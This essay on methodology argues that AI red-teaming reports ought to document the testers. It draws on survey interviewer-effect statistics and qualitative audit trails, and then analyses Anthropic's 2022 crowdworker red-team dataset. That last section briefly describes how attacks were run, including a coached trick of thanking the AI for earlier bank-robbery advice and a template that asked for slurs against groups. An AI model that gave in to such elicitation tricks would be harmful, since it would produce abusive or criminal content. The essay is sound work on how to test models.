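# Recording the tester as well as the model in AI red-teaming

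## Why the person asking matters to the result

Red-teaming means probing an AI system to make it show harmful or unwanted behaviour, usually so that its developer can fix the fault before other people find it. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. The colour red referred to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the term spread to computer security and then to AI companies. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

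A behavioural evaluation tests what a model does in given circumstances, rather than inspecting its internals. It overlaps with red-teaming, but an evaluator tends to fix the circumstances in advance and count how often a behaviour occurs, while a red-teamer improvises and looks for failures. Both need an elicitor to draw the behaviour out. The elicitor can be a human tester who converses with the model, the author of a scenario, or another AI model following instructions that people wrote. Elicitors vary a great deal. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and found teams of handpicked experts, teams of crowdworkers or conference visitors, and teams of language models. More than 2,000 volunteers, from security consultants to children who could not program, took part in red-teaming at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

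The record of such a test usually includes the version of the target model (the model under test), its settings, the prompts, a transcript of each conversation, and a score for whether the unwanted behaviour occurred. It often says little about the tester beyond a headcount or a general word such as "experts". Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting results, and the organisation published specific examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of their six cases. Practitioners do not seem very concerned that reports leave out the tester. Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, interviewed 17 of them and identified four things they agreed a report needs: the threat model (who might do what harm, and how), details of the method, the harms elicited, and information that helps developers fix them. A description of the tester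 could go under method, but it is not a separate item. Gillespie and colleagues think the vocabulary contributes to this, because using "red-teaming" as a verb obscures the workforce.

Readers need to know who tested a model if they want to use the record to judge how easily others could get the same result. Suppose a model explained how to defeat a certain lock in 12 of 40 conversations. If the tester was a novice, this suggests that almost anyone could get the explanation, but if the tester was a locksmith, it may show only that someone who already knows the answer can lead the model to it.

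Reproducing the finding requires the exact wording, the settings, the number of attempts, and the rule for giving up. If all of that is on file, the tester's occupation hardly matters. An auditor, who checks whether the claim follows from the evidence, also needs information that a transcript would not show, such as whether the tester discarded conversations, who did the scoring, and whether anyone's pay or job depended on the outcome. Nor would a transcript show the tester's ties to the company. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees who red-team their own company's product may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaching a non-disclosure agreement, and that companies sometimes reward outside experts with API credits or job opportunities.

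### Rice and the destitute men

Survey researchers have worked on a similar problem for about a century. They use the term "interviewer effect" for a difference in answers caused by who asks or how they ask. The American sociologist Stuart Rice published the first study of it, "Contagious Bias in the Interview", in 1929. Rice had some firsthand experience of the problem. Amstat News' *Stuart Arthur Rice* describes how he moved from student activism and work for a radical party to social work, and then to statistics.

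Rice's material came from interviews with some 2,000 applicants for public charity in New York City. The interviewers recorded each man's own explanation of why he was destitute, and added their own. Rice compared two of the twelve interviewers, one a prohibitionist and the other a socialist, and found that the prohibitionist's records leaned towards drink as the cause and the socialist's towards industrial conditions. The fullest early appraisal of the study is in NORC's *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a report by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. On the interviewers' own explanations, the report puts the widest gap between the two at 29% against 73%. On the men's answers it was 11% against 34%. (The report does not match these figures to a particular cause or interviewer.)

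The two interviewers held opposed theories of poverty, so it is no surprise that they explained it differently. The study became famous because the men's own answers also differed by interviewer. Rice attributed this to contagion, meaning that the interviewer's opinion had passed to the man, who repeated it as his own. NORC was not persuaded, because Rice had offered no proof that anything passed between them, and an interviewer might just as well have written down what he expected to hear. The article also left out the form of the questions, the number of men each of the two had seen, and the results for the other ten interviewers. NORC called the findings "uninterpretable" on these grounds, so the study that opened the subject failed because its record was incomplete.

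Later experiments, which NORC also summarises, give evidence for both explanations. In 1950 Smith and Hyman played recorded interviews to 117 people, most of whom had worked as interviewers. An actor portrayed a prejudiced isolationist in one recording and a well-read supporter of foreign engagement in the other, and the experimenters placed test replies in both. Judges who heard those replies without the rest of the interview agreed on what they meant. They coded the reply to a question about whether the United States was spending too much on European recovery as "about right". Of the listeners, 53% coded it as "too much" when the isolationist gave it, but only 9% did when the other man gave it. The listeners could not influence the recorded replies, so the difference arose entirely in their coding.

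In 1946, Robinson and Rohde found a gap that is easier to attribute to the respondents. They had interviewers ask matched samples of New Yorkers about Jews, and interviewers whom respondents could take for Jewish recorded fewer antisemitic answers. The largest difference was 18.5 percentage points.

In red-teaming, different testers can get different replies from the same model, and if they also score the replies, they can judge the same one differently.

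### Measuring the effect

The usual measure of an interviewer effect is the intraclass correlation, written ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between interviewers. Beullens and Loosveldt (2016), in *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey*, set it out as follows. Each answer is the sum of an overall average, a deviation that belongs to the interviewer, and a remainder that belongs to the respondent and to chance. If σ²_int is the variance of the interviewers' deviations and σ²_ε the variance of the remainder, then

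ρ = σ²_int / (σ²_int + σ²_ε)

At ρ = 0, it makes no difference who asked. At ρ = 1, everyone questioned by the same interviewer gives the same answer, so all the variation is between interviewers.

The design effect turns ρ into a statement about precision:

deff = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of interviews per interviewer, and deff is the factor by which the variance of the survey's average grows because answers cluster by interviewer. *The anchoring method*, a 2022 paper on estimating interviewer effects, treats 35 respondents per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical, which gives deff = 1 + 34 × 0.03 = 2.02. If 40 interviewers each complete 35 interviews, even this small correlation makes the average of their 1,400 answers only as precise as the average of 1,400 / 2.02, or about 693, independent answers. The margin of error grows by a factor of √2.02, or about 42%.

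More interviews by the same people add less and less to the effective sample. As m grows, the effective sample approaches but never exceeds the number of interviewers divided by ρ, which in this example is 40 / 0.03, or roughly 1,333. Only more interviewers can raise that limit. This matters for red-teaming, where a handful of testers may each hold hundreds of conversations.

Beullens and Loosveldt report that published values of ρ mostly lie between 0.00 and 0.05 and sometimes reach 0.10. Values are much higher in some countries of the European Social Survey. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, which draws on nine surveys from one research centre, reports that estimates are unstable with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most surveys employ, and that pooling them gives somewhat smaller values than earlier literature had suggested. So 0.03 is a fair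 but rough working figure for an ordinary survey question.

Researchers can compute ρ only if the record shows who conducted each interview, and a project with a single interviewer has no variation between interviewers to measure. NORC, following the sociologist Robert Merton, thought survey researchers had noticed interviewer effects when others had not because they worked in teams on the same questionnaire, so their disagreements came to light, while a psychiatrist or anthropologist working alone had no colleague's results to compare. But reporting these effects did not become a habit. Beullens and Loosveldt screened 221 substantive articles published in 2013 that used the European Social Survey. Thirteen contained the word "interviewer", and none of them took interviewer effects into account.

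### Why red-teaming may be worse than a survey

The typical values come from standardised surveys, whose designers try hard to make interviewers interchangeable. On fixed questions they largely succeed. In Cleveland in 1948, NORC gave pairs of interviewers alternate households in the same neighbourhoods and compared their results on some 45 questions. Only five showed significant differences at the 5% level, and chance alone would have produced about two. In Denver a year later, with 45 interviewers and equivalent samples, the differences were significant on eight of 21 fixed-response opinion questions. Six of those eight belonged to one tedious list about people's interest in public issues, which NORC suspected the interviewers had hurried through.

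Interviewers' results differed more where they had to use their own judgement. In Denver they also rated the respondents and their homes, and on four of six such ratings, the differences between interviewers had less than a one in 10,000 probability of arising by chance. On the open questions, one interviewer's respondents gave an average of 0.80 answers each, while another's in the same part of the city gave 2.60. NORC concluded that interviewers vary more when their instructions leave more of their behaviour open.

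A test with fixed questions and scoring gives the tester about as little discretion as the Cleveland questionnaire gave its interviewers. Red-teamers choose the topic and the opening line, decide how to follow up each reply and when to give up, and in some projects also score the result. If NORC's explanation also applies to red-teaming, ρ for red-teamers should be well above 0.03, but this is an inference from surveys, not a measurement.

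Interviewers can also affect a survey at more than one point. *Explaining Interviewer Effects*, the 2017 research synthesis by Brady West and Annelies Blom, covers effects on who gets into the sample, who agrees to take part, what participants answer and how their answers are processed. Red-teaming has rough counterparts to most of these. For example, testers decide which harms to try to provoke long before they score a reply.

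### Bias and variance

Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) write in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* that interviewers can introduce error as bias or as variance. ρ measures variance, the differences between interviewers that make the average less certain. Bias shifts the average itself. If every interviewer on a project pushes answers the same way by the same amount, ρ is zero and the margin of error looks good even though the result is wrong.

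*Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes, for example, a national survey in which interviewers new to the project obtained more reports of marijuana and cocaine use than experienced ones. Part of the reason may be that experienced interviewers persuade more non-users to take part. A survey office that had hired only newcomers would have published a higher rate of drug use, and it could not have detected the difference by comparing its interviewers with one another.

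Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who had limited time, concentrated on harms that were easy to provoke, so harms that take a more complicated attack might go untested. Hiring another hundred crowdworkers on the same terms would reduce the uncertainty in the result but would not correct this bias. Finding such a bias requires either a true value to compare with the result or a different kind of tester.

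A model has no single true rate of misbehaviour, because the rate depends on who uses the model and what they ask. The rate for determined attackers is a different quantity from the rate for ordinary users. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly notes that a testing tool built to imitate malicious attackers will not fully represent the damage an AI assistant might do on its own while serving a benign user. Whether a tester's results are biased therefore depends on whom the tester was standing in for, and if the record omits this, readers can't tell whose rate the reported percentage estimates.

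Variation between testers is useful when the aim is to find out whether a failure exists at all, because testers who try different things can find failures that others miss. But presenting the number of failures such a team found as a rate is misleading.

### How a model differs from a respondent

An AI model can be reset and questioned again by a different tester, an advantage that survey researchers lack with human respondents. Beullens and Loosveldt note that a second interviewer can question the same people only in special designs such as panel surveys. Even then, NORC found, respondents may remember their first answers. Interviewers are also hard to assign at random because they usually work near where they live, so real differences between districts look like differences between interviewers. Alfred Kinsey's study of male sexual behaviour had a worse version of this problem, because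 it steered men with promiscuous histories towards its senior interviewers. One interviewer put the incidence of homosexuality at 17.6% and another at 11.8%, but nobody can say how much of that gap was due to the interviewers themselves.

The tester's effect should be cheaper to measure and easier to isolate in AI than in surveys. A researcher with access to a model can give every tester the same version in the same starting state, assign topics at random, and run each prompt many times to see how much the replies vary on their own. If the system stores no memory between conversations, nothing carries over from one tester to the next.

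Survey figures for ρ do not transfer to red-teaming, because a red-team has only one respondent, the model. In a survey, most of the remaining variance, σ²_ε, comes from real differences between respondents. In a red-team, it comes from randomness in the model's replies and any differences in topic that the design leaves in. If this remaining variance is small, a modest difference between testers can make up a large share of the total.

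A model also has no access to a tester's face, accent or surname unless these get into the text, which rules out the kind of effect Robinson and Rohde found, at least in its original form. One could object that a complete transcript makes facts about the tester redundant, since it contains everything that acted on the model, and the same words from anybody else would have had the same chance of getting the same reply. I see no good answer to this objection for a single conversation, but the case for recording the tester doesn't require one.

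The percentage reported for a whole set of conversations depends on the tester in ways that the transcripts cannot show. They leave out which questions the tester never thought of, why the tester pressed on in one conversation and gave up in another, and how many attempts went unsaved.

Resetting also works only while someone still has the model. Once a developer withdraws a version without releasing its weights, outsiders can no longer repeat the question and have only what the testers recorded at the time.

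## How qualitative researchers document themselves

Qualitative researchers study how people understand their own experience, mostly through long interviews in which the interviewer may reword, reorder or add questions to follow up on what the respondent says. The same person often interprets the answers afterwards. Because many of these studies have only one interviewer and no fixed questionnaire, researchers often cannot compare interviewers as survey researchers do. The field instead tried to make researchers auditable by having them record their own decisions, expectations and background in enough detail for someone else to check.

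Red-teamers improvise much as qualitative researchers do, so qualitative research is a better guide for them than survey research. Qualitative researchers have also argued for some forty years about how to document themselves, long enough to learn which parts of these records people fill in.

### An audit modelled on accounting

An audit trail is documentation that lets an outsider follow a study from raw data to conclusion and check each step. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba brought the idea into qualitative research with their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*. *Expert qualitative researchers and the use of audit trails* (Cutcliffe and McKenna, 2004) traces it further back, to a 1983 doctoral dissertation by E. S. Halpern that shows the influence of financial auditing. Halpern thought the procedure would work for every form of inquiry, but Lincoln and Guba warned that a qualitative study might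 not need all of Halpern's six categories of material.

They asked the auditor mainly to decide whether the findings rest on the data, whether the inferences are logical, and how far the researcher's bias has affected the result. Simply Psychology's *Audit Trail In Qualitative Research* lists examples of what belongs in each of Halpern's categories. Combined with the auditor's tasks, these examples suggest the following checks.

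| Category | What goes in it | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings, transcripts, field notes, documents | Find a published quotation in the recording and hear the question that led to it |
| Data reduction and analysis products | Codes (labels attached to passages), summaries, working hypotheses | Code a sample of passages afresh and compare the labels |
| Data reconstruction and synthesis products | Themes, interpretations, inferences | Trace a theme back to its passages and look for others that contradict it |
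| Process notes | Decisions about method, difficulties, reflections on the work | Find out when and why the researcher changed a question or dropped an interview |
| Materials on intentions and dispositions | Research proposal, field journal, reflexive notes | Compare what the researcher expected with what the study found |
| Instrument development information | Pilot forms and surveys | See whether early wording led respondents, and what the pilot changed |

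Suppose a researcher interviews twelve nurses and concludes that nurses hide their mistakes from managers. An auditor checks the nine passages coded under that theme against the transcripts and finds that five are answers to the question "Did you feel you had to keep it quiet?" The process notes show that the researcher added this question after the fourth interview, and the proposal shows that she expected concealment from the start. The conclusion may still be true, but the auditor knows to read the first four interviews closely, because the researcher had not yet begun suggesting the answer.

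Lincoln and Guba saw some use in keeping the auditor away until the study was nearly finished, so that the researcher could not co-opt the auditor. Akkerman, Admiraal and colleagues (2008) adapted Halpern's audit procedure in *Auditing quality of research in social sciences* for exploratory studies, in which readers often cannot tell how the researchers assured quality. *Audit summary*, a report of an audit based on their version, describes four steps: getting to know the study, planning the audit, carrying it out and writing it up. The auditor and the researcher chose the criteria together (whether the work was visible, comprehensible and acceptable) and concentrated on the introduction and methods. Unlike the auditor Lincoln and Guba had in mind, this one met with the researcher along the way to improve the study.

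That arrangement probably produces a better study, but it also gives the auditor a stake in the study, and an audit of the methods section is weak evidence about the findings. *Reflections and review on the audit procedure*, which draws on its authors' own experience and a review of studies that used audits, recommends that researchers report their relationship to the auditor and the purpose of the audit, and make the audit trail available for review.

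### Memos written before the answer is known

Most of the material in Halpern's categories is a by-product of the research, but researchers have to write the material on intentions and dispositions separately. They usually do this in reflexive memos, which are dated notes recording their expectations, reactions and choices as they work. Tina Koch, a professor of nursing who wrote a commentary on Cutcliffe and McKenna, recommends a daily journal that covers decisions about method, theoretical ideas and the researcher's own emotions, including whatever confronted or disturbed them. EdTech Books' *Audit trail* adds sampling decisions, ethical concerns and the observer's position in relation to what they are observing. It is sensible to write straight after each interview and whenever a question, a plan or an interpretation changes.

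The researcher in the nursing example might have written this (the memo is invented):

> 12 May, 18:10. Interview 4, staff nurse, 50 minutes. Not yet transcribed. She gave a dose late and "sorted it out" with a colleague. I took that to mean they hid it, but I didn't ask. I worked on a ward like this for six years and we did hide things, so I may be hearing my own ward. She knows I was a nurse. Twice she said "you know how it is", I nodded, and she stopped there. I expect at least six of the remaining eight to describe hiding something. If most of them report their mistakes, I'm wrong about this place. From interview 5 on, I'll ask directly: "Did you feel you had to keep it quiet?" That may be leading. "What happened next?" would be safer, but I only get 50 minutes with each of them.

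A transcript would not show the shared occupation unless someone mentioned it, and an audio recording would not catch the nods. The memo records both, and together they explain why the nurse left her story unfinished. It also gives the date and reason for the change of wording, and makes a prediction that the researcher can check against the next eight interviews.

A later recollection can't replace a note written at the time, because researchers writing up a study already know how it came out and can sincerely remember having been more open-minded than they were. If this researcher had written in the final paper that she was aware of her nursing background and took care not to lead anyone, no reader could have checked it. In her note of 12 May, she recorded what she expected before she knew whether she was right, along with a doubt about her own question that she had every reason to leave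 out later.

The date is useful only if other people can verify it, for example because the file sits in a system that logs changes. The researcher also has to keep the complete journal, because someone who wrote sixty memos and publishes three can choose the three that look best.

Koch herself analyses the journal as data and includes it in the published text so that readers can see how she reached an interpretation. Her article *Establishing rigour in qualitative research*, first published in 1994, demonstrates this with a study of older patients on two wards of a 1,000-bed British hospital. She argues that readers can trust a study if they can audit the researcher's influences and actions as well as the events.

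### What the checklists require

Readers usually see only the published paper, not the full audit trail. Since 2007, many health journals have asked authors to complete COREQ, a checklist for interviews and focus groups. Tong, Sainsbury and Craig (2007), in *Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)*, collected 76 items from 22 existing checklists and reduced them to 32, eight of which concern the research team. They reasoned that qualitative researchers cannot avoid personal bias altogether, so researchers should describe themselves and let readers judge how that bias might have affected the results. In their example, a clinician who interviews patients may understand the illness deeply, but the patients may hold back if they believe their answers will affect their treatment.

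de Jong, van der Willik and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-review demonstrates improved reporting quality of qualitative reviews following the publication*, looked at how often papers comply. They gathered 2,775 COREQ appraisals of individual studies, which other researchers had made while reviewing the literature, and compared studies published before 2007 with those published after 2008. The percentages below are the shares of studies that reported each fact about the team.

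| COREQ item | What the authors should report | Before 2007 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Which author conducted the interviews | 51% | 58% |
| Credentials | Qualifications such as a PhD or MD | 41% | 42% |
| Occupation | The researcher's job at the time of the study | 43% | 41% |
| Gender | Whether the researcher was male or female | 38% | 45% |
| Experience and training | What prepared the researcher for the work | 20% | 26% |
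| Relationship established | Whether researcher and participants knew each other beforehand | 18% | 18% |
| Participants' knowledge of the interviewer | What they knew of the researcher's goals and reasons | 15% | 16% |
| Interviewer characteristics | Bias, assumptions, and reasons for and interest in the topic | 16% | 23% |

The average paper reported 2.57 of the eight items before COREQ and 2.86 after it. Only the gains for the interviewer's identity and training remained statistically significant after de Jong and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Authors reported the rest of the study much more fully. After 2008, 96% gave the sample size and 83% reported whether they had recorded the interviews. They gave job titles more often than they stated assumptions, although assumptions are more useful to an auditor looking for bias.

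These figures have weaknesses. Many reviewers dropped items from the checklist, so the figure for interviewer characteristics is based on about 900 appraisals. Some reviewers may also have excluded badly reported studies, in which case true compliance is lower. And reporting might have improved without COREQ. Still, later reviews found much the same pattern. *Emotional Experiences of the Home‐Dwelling Older Adults During the Isolation* covers 43 studies from the COVID-19 pandemic. All 43 reported their sampling method and number of participants, but only 11 described the researchers' experience and training, and only eight described the researchers' assumptions or interests.

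The main alternative to COREQ is the Standards for Reporting Qualitative Research (SRQR), published in 2014, which applies to any qualitative method. Only one of its 21 items covers the researchers themselves, but that item goes further than COREQ's eight. Researchers should describe their attributes, experience, assumptions and relationships with participants, and also discuss how these may have interacted with the questions, methods and results. SRQR also has separate items for conflicts of interest and the funder's role, which COREQ lacks. Compliance with SRQR is no better than with COREQ. *Reporting quality of qualitative health studies published by Peruvian authors* (Rojas-Miliano, Dámaso-Román and colleagues, 2026) scored 147 recent studies and found that 95.9% had an adequate abstract, while 37.4% adequately reported the researchers' characteristics.

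Authors usually meet these requirements with a positionality statement, which describes the background, commitments and interests they bring to the subject. Some of these statements are much more useful to readers than others. In *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research*, the psychologists Braun and Clarke (2024) describe their training in critical psychology, list the methods they have used or supervised, and name others, such as ethnography, that they have taught but never used. Readers can tell from this where to trust their advice less. *A qualitative analysis of parents' beliefs about portable pool safety behaviours* has a more typical statement. It identifies three university researchers and one from industry, lists the team's fields of knowledge, and reports that the team kept a reflexive journal and talked openly about bias. Readers don't learn what the researchers expected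 to find or whether the journal changed anything.

### Objections and replies

Braun and Clarke are also sharp critics of COREQ. They distinguish qualitative research that aims at accuracy and standardisation ("small q") from research that treats the researcher's subjectivity as a resource ("Big Q"). They think COREQ mixes the two, because some of its wording treats the researcher's influence as contamination and some treats it as something to reflect on. Its items on data saturation (the point at which new interviews add nothing) and on participants' feedback about the findings make little sense in a study that never assumed one correct reading. They also distrust how Tong and colleagues built the list, because merging old checklists carries over their assumptions. Buus and Perron (2020), in *The quality of quality criteria*, tried to repeat that process but could not do so reliably, and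 concluded that the final items had distorted the meaning of the originals.

Braun and Clarke wrote their own guidelines for Big Q research, partly because beginners need some structure and partly to give authors something to cite when a reviewer insists on an unsuitable criterion. The EQUATOR register of reporting guidelines for health research now includes them. Other researchers edit an existing checklist. *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes*, a 2026 review of studies of transplant recipients, removed 19 COREQ items, added four and reworded two. *Contextual patterns in publicly reported non-traumatic sudden deaths among university students* involved no interviews, so it marked the items about the interviewer as not applicable and explained why.

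This seems to solve the problem of fit well enough, provided that each item comes with a reason that people can test against the particular study. The reason matters for gender, for example. *Gender in the consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ) checklist* (Albury, Pope and colleagues, 2021) supports the checklist's aims but singles out the question "Was the researcher male or female?" An interviewer's gender could plausibly affect what people say in face-to-face interviews about childbirth. If the study analyses press reports instead, the researcher's gender cannot affect what the reports contain, though it might affect how the researcher reads them.

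Another complaint is that researchers fill in the forms without doing the thinking. *Constructing Research Quality* (Buus, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared eight articles with the COREQ forms their authors had submitted. Some answers were misleading, inconsistent or padded, and authors tried to satisfy items that did not suit their study. The paper calls this "overobedience" and attributes it to authors wanting to seem credible and avoid scrutiny. Eight articles are too few to show how common it is, but anyone who has to get past an editor has the same incentive. Positionality statements attract the same criticism, as in the subtitle of *Positioning Positionality and Reflecting on Reflexivity* (2025), "Moving From Performance to Practice".

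The best reply is to ask for information that is harder to produce by formula. A prediction dated before the interviews is harder to fake than a later statement that "the team reflected on its biases", and so is a list of the questions that changed, with the reason for each change. Braun and Clarke's view that positioning should cover training, experience and research values rather than personal disclosures supports this approach, because a reader can connect those facts to particular choices in the study. It also means researchers don't have to publish private details that have no bearing on the result.

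Even an honest memo contains only what its writer noticed. Braun and Clarke accept that researchers have limited insight into their own assumptions, and think continued reflection can uncover some of them. They may be right, but people are badly placed to write down their own blind spots. A second interviewer with different commitments would expose some of them, which is how Rice's two interviewers first attracted attention. Where a project has the resources to compare interviewers, the memo should supplement that comparison.

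Cutcliffe and McKenna raise the most fundamental objection. They argue that a complete audit trail may do little to make the findings credible, because two people can reason soundly from the same evidence to different conclusions. Their example is the close observation of suicidal patients, some of whom kill themselves while nurses are watching. One response is to train nurses to observe better, and another is to replace observation with care that tries to restore hope. An auditor could prefer the second without showing that the first was illogical. They add that experienced researchers often reach their best interpretations by intuition and cannot say how, so a missing trail need not count against them. Cutcliffe and McKenna would rather judge a theory by whether it explains, predicts and solves problems for the people it concerns.

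Koch replies that their view of auditing is too narrow. She sees the reader as the auditor, who may reach a different interpretation but still be able to follow how the researcher reached hers. She admits that she is tempted to analyse data intuitively and says experience gives her the confidence to do so, but she thinks novices need rules.

The exemption for experts is also hard to apply, because Cutcliffe and McKenna decline to specify how much experience makes someone an expert. Readers would have to decide for themselves, so somebody has to document the researcher's training and track record. Judging a theory by its usefulness is reasonable when people have time to try it out, but it helps less when someone must decide now whether to rely on a finding.

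Cutcliffe and McKenna are right on the main point, though, because a researcher can keep every note and still be wrong. Some makers of checklists accept this. *The SRQR guidelines for writing qualitative research articles* recommends SRQR for reviewing how well a study is reported, and a different tool for appraising its quality. A trail gives somebody else the chance to find the mistake. How often auditors do find mistakes is much less clear, because accounts of audits describe how people carry them out rather than how many errors they catch. Researchers could measure this by planting errors in a trail, much as Smith and Hyman planted test replies in their recorded interviews, and counting how many the auditors find.

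## Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker dataset

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke its language models into bad behaviour. They produced 38,961 attacks, each a separate conversation, which Anthropic released publicly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the methods in detail and reproduces the instructions. The dataset is the only full public one that Feffer and colleagues mention among the exercises they reviewed. Although the models are long obsolete, outsiders can still use the dataset to study how much the results depended on who was testing, because it records which attacks came from the same person.

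### How the attacks worked

Most of the workers (307) came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and 17 came from Upwork, a platform for freelancers. Anthropic told them to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It listed example topics but let workers choose their own. It also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Before starting, each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a bad reply and provided Anthropic with training data. Conversations usually ended within four turns, and the worker then rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

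Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were talking to. There were twelve models, in three sizes and four types:

- The plain model had no real safety measures.
- The prompted model worked from 14 example conversations that showed helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.
- The rejection sampling model generated 16 replies, and the worker saw only the two that an automated scorer ranked least harmful.
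- The RLHF model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this case meant training it to produce replies that the same scorer rated highly.

The scorer had learned what counts as harmful from the workers themselves, through their choices between pairs of replies from the largest prompted model.

### What Anthropic recorded about the workers

Ganguli and colleagues include a datasheet, a standard form describing a dataset's contents, that lists ten fields. Four of these come from the worker or describe the worker. The table lists these four alongside other facts about the workers that would help in interpreting the attacks.

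| Fact about the worker | What Anthropic released | Can a reader connect it to an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An arbitrary number | Yes |
| Platform | Upwork or Mechanical Turk | Yes |
| Plan for the attack | The worker's own description | Yes |
| Opinion of the result | The worker's rating from 0 to 4 | Yes |
| Age, gender, education and so on | Totals for the 115 workers who answered a survey | No |
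| Extra coaching | A description of the group that received it | Only in part |
| Expertise in the topic | Nothing, because Anthropic did not know it | No |

The worker numbers run from 0 to 318, which makes 319 people rather than 324. The datasheet does not explain the difference. Anthropic removed conversations that seemed to contain personal information, and these may have included every conversation from five workers.

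The plan resembles a reflexive memo in some ways. Workers wrote it before they saw any replies, so the outcome could not influence it, and a reader can check whether they got what they were after or found something else by accident. But it covers only what workers meant to do. Anthropic did not ask them how they expected the model to respond or why they stopped when they did.

The survey was anonymous, and Anthropic kept no worker number with the answers. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from studying whether a worker's background affected the type or success of the attacks. Only 115 workers (35%) answered, and nobody can tell whether they included the most active ones. Anonymity did protect workers, because some categories contain a single person, and publishing the answers next to each attack could have exposed someone. Anthropic could have avoided that risk by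 linking the answers to the attacks internally, with the workers' consent, and publishing only the results of the analysis.

Ganguli and colleagues write that 79% of the workers identified as white and 66% had at least a college degree, but their table of 115 people gives 82% and 64%. The percentages in the text probably describe a larger group. A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), prints the same 115 answers under "general workers", beside those of 28 "select workers". Combining the two groups gives 113 white workers out of 143 (79%) and 94 with degrees (66%), matching the percentages in the text.

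The discrepancy is harmless, but the select group matters for interpreting the attacks. The group was around 30 people who regularly received high-priority tasks. About half came from Upwork, and the rest were Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification. Anthropic talked to them daily on Slack and at one point sent them a list of tricks. One was to thank the AI for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and ask for more. If a select worker used this trick, the transcript would look as if the worker had thought of it. The platform field identifies only about half of the group, so a reader can't fully separate coached attacks from the others.

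### About 50 people made most of the attacks

Around 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers were much better at attacking the models than others. They used a mixed model, a statistical method, to estimate how far each worker's results were above or below average after allowing for which AI model the worker was attacking.

Not all of the prolific workers put much thought into their conversations. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and changed only the letter and the group.

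Other red-teaming projects have been similarly concentrated among a few participants. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of a platform for security challenges. The median user made 18 attempts, and one user made 37,698, almost as many as all of Anthropic's workers together. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) suggests that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of a public competition.

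The design effect from survey research, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, can be used to estimate roughly how much information the 38,961 attacks contain if attacks by the same worker tend to have similar results. Here m is the average number of attacks per worker, and ρ is the correlation between the results of attacks by the same worker. Ganguli and colleagues do not report ρ, so the calculation below assumes ρ = 0.05.

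If all 324 workers had made the same number of attacks, m would be 38,961 / 324, or about 120, and the design effect would be 1 + 119 × 0.05, or about 7. Dividing 38,961 by 7 gives an effective sample size of about 5,600 independent attacks.

The workers' shares were far from equal, and busy workers count for more. The right value of m in that case is Σm² / Σm, which is the answer you would get on average if you picked an attack at random and asked how many attacks its author had made. The reported concentration is enough for an estimate:

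- 50 workers made 80% of the attacks, or about 623 each.
- The other 274 made 20%, or about 28 each.
- Σm² is therefore about 50 × 623² + 274 × 28², or 19.6 million.
- Dividing by 38,961 gives m ≈ 504.

The design effect is then 1 + 503 × 0.05, or about 26, so the 38,961 attacks carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it treats the 50 busiest workers as equally busy, and any inequality among them would raise m. More attacks from the same people in the same proportions would barely raise the effective number. With shares this unequal, the 324 workers are equivalent to about 77 equally busy ones (38,961 / 504), so at ρ = 0.05 the effective number of attacks cannot exceed 77 / 0.05, or about 1,550.

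The result depends heavily on the assumed ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Effective attacks if all workers had been equally busy | Effective attacks with the actual concentration | Margin of error on a 35% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,961 | 38,961 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.01 | 17,800 | 6,500 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.05 | 5,600 | 1,500 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.10 | 3,000 | 760 | ±3.4 points |

(The last column uses the actual concentration, and 35% is roughly how often workers rated their own attacks as successful.)

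Medical trials run in several hospitals or clinics give some idea of what ρ might be, since their results can also depend on who does the work. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* cites a review of primary care studies that found a median ρ of 0.01, and another of surgical trials in which 44% of the values exceeded 0.05. Red-teaming seems closer to surgery than to primary care, because skill matters more, but this is only an analogy.

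The released dataset includes worker numbers, so anyone can fit a mixed model and calculate ρ from the variance between workers and the residual variance, instead of relying on an analogy. Ganguli and colleagues fitted such a model and plotted the estimate for each worker, but did not report the two variances.

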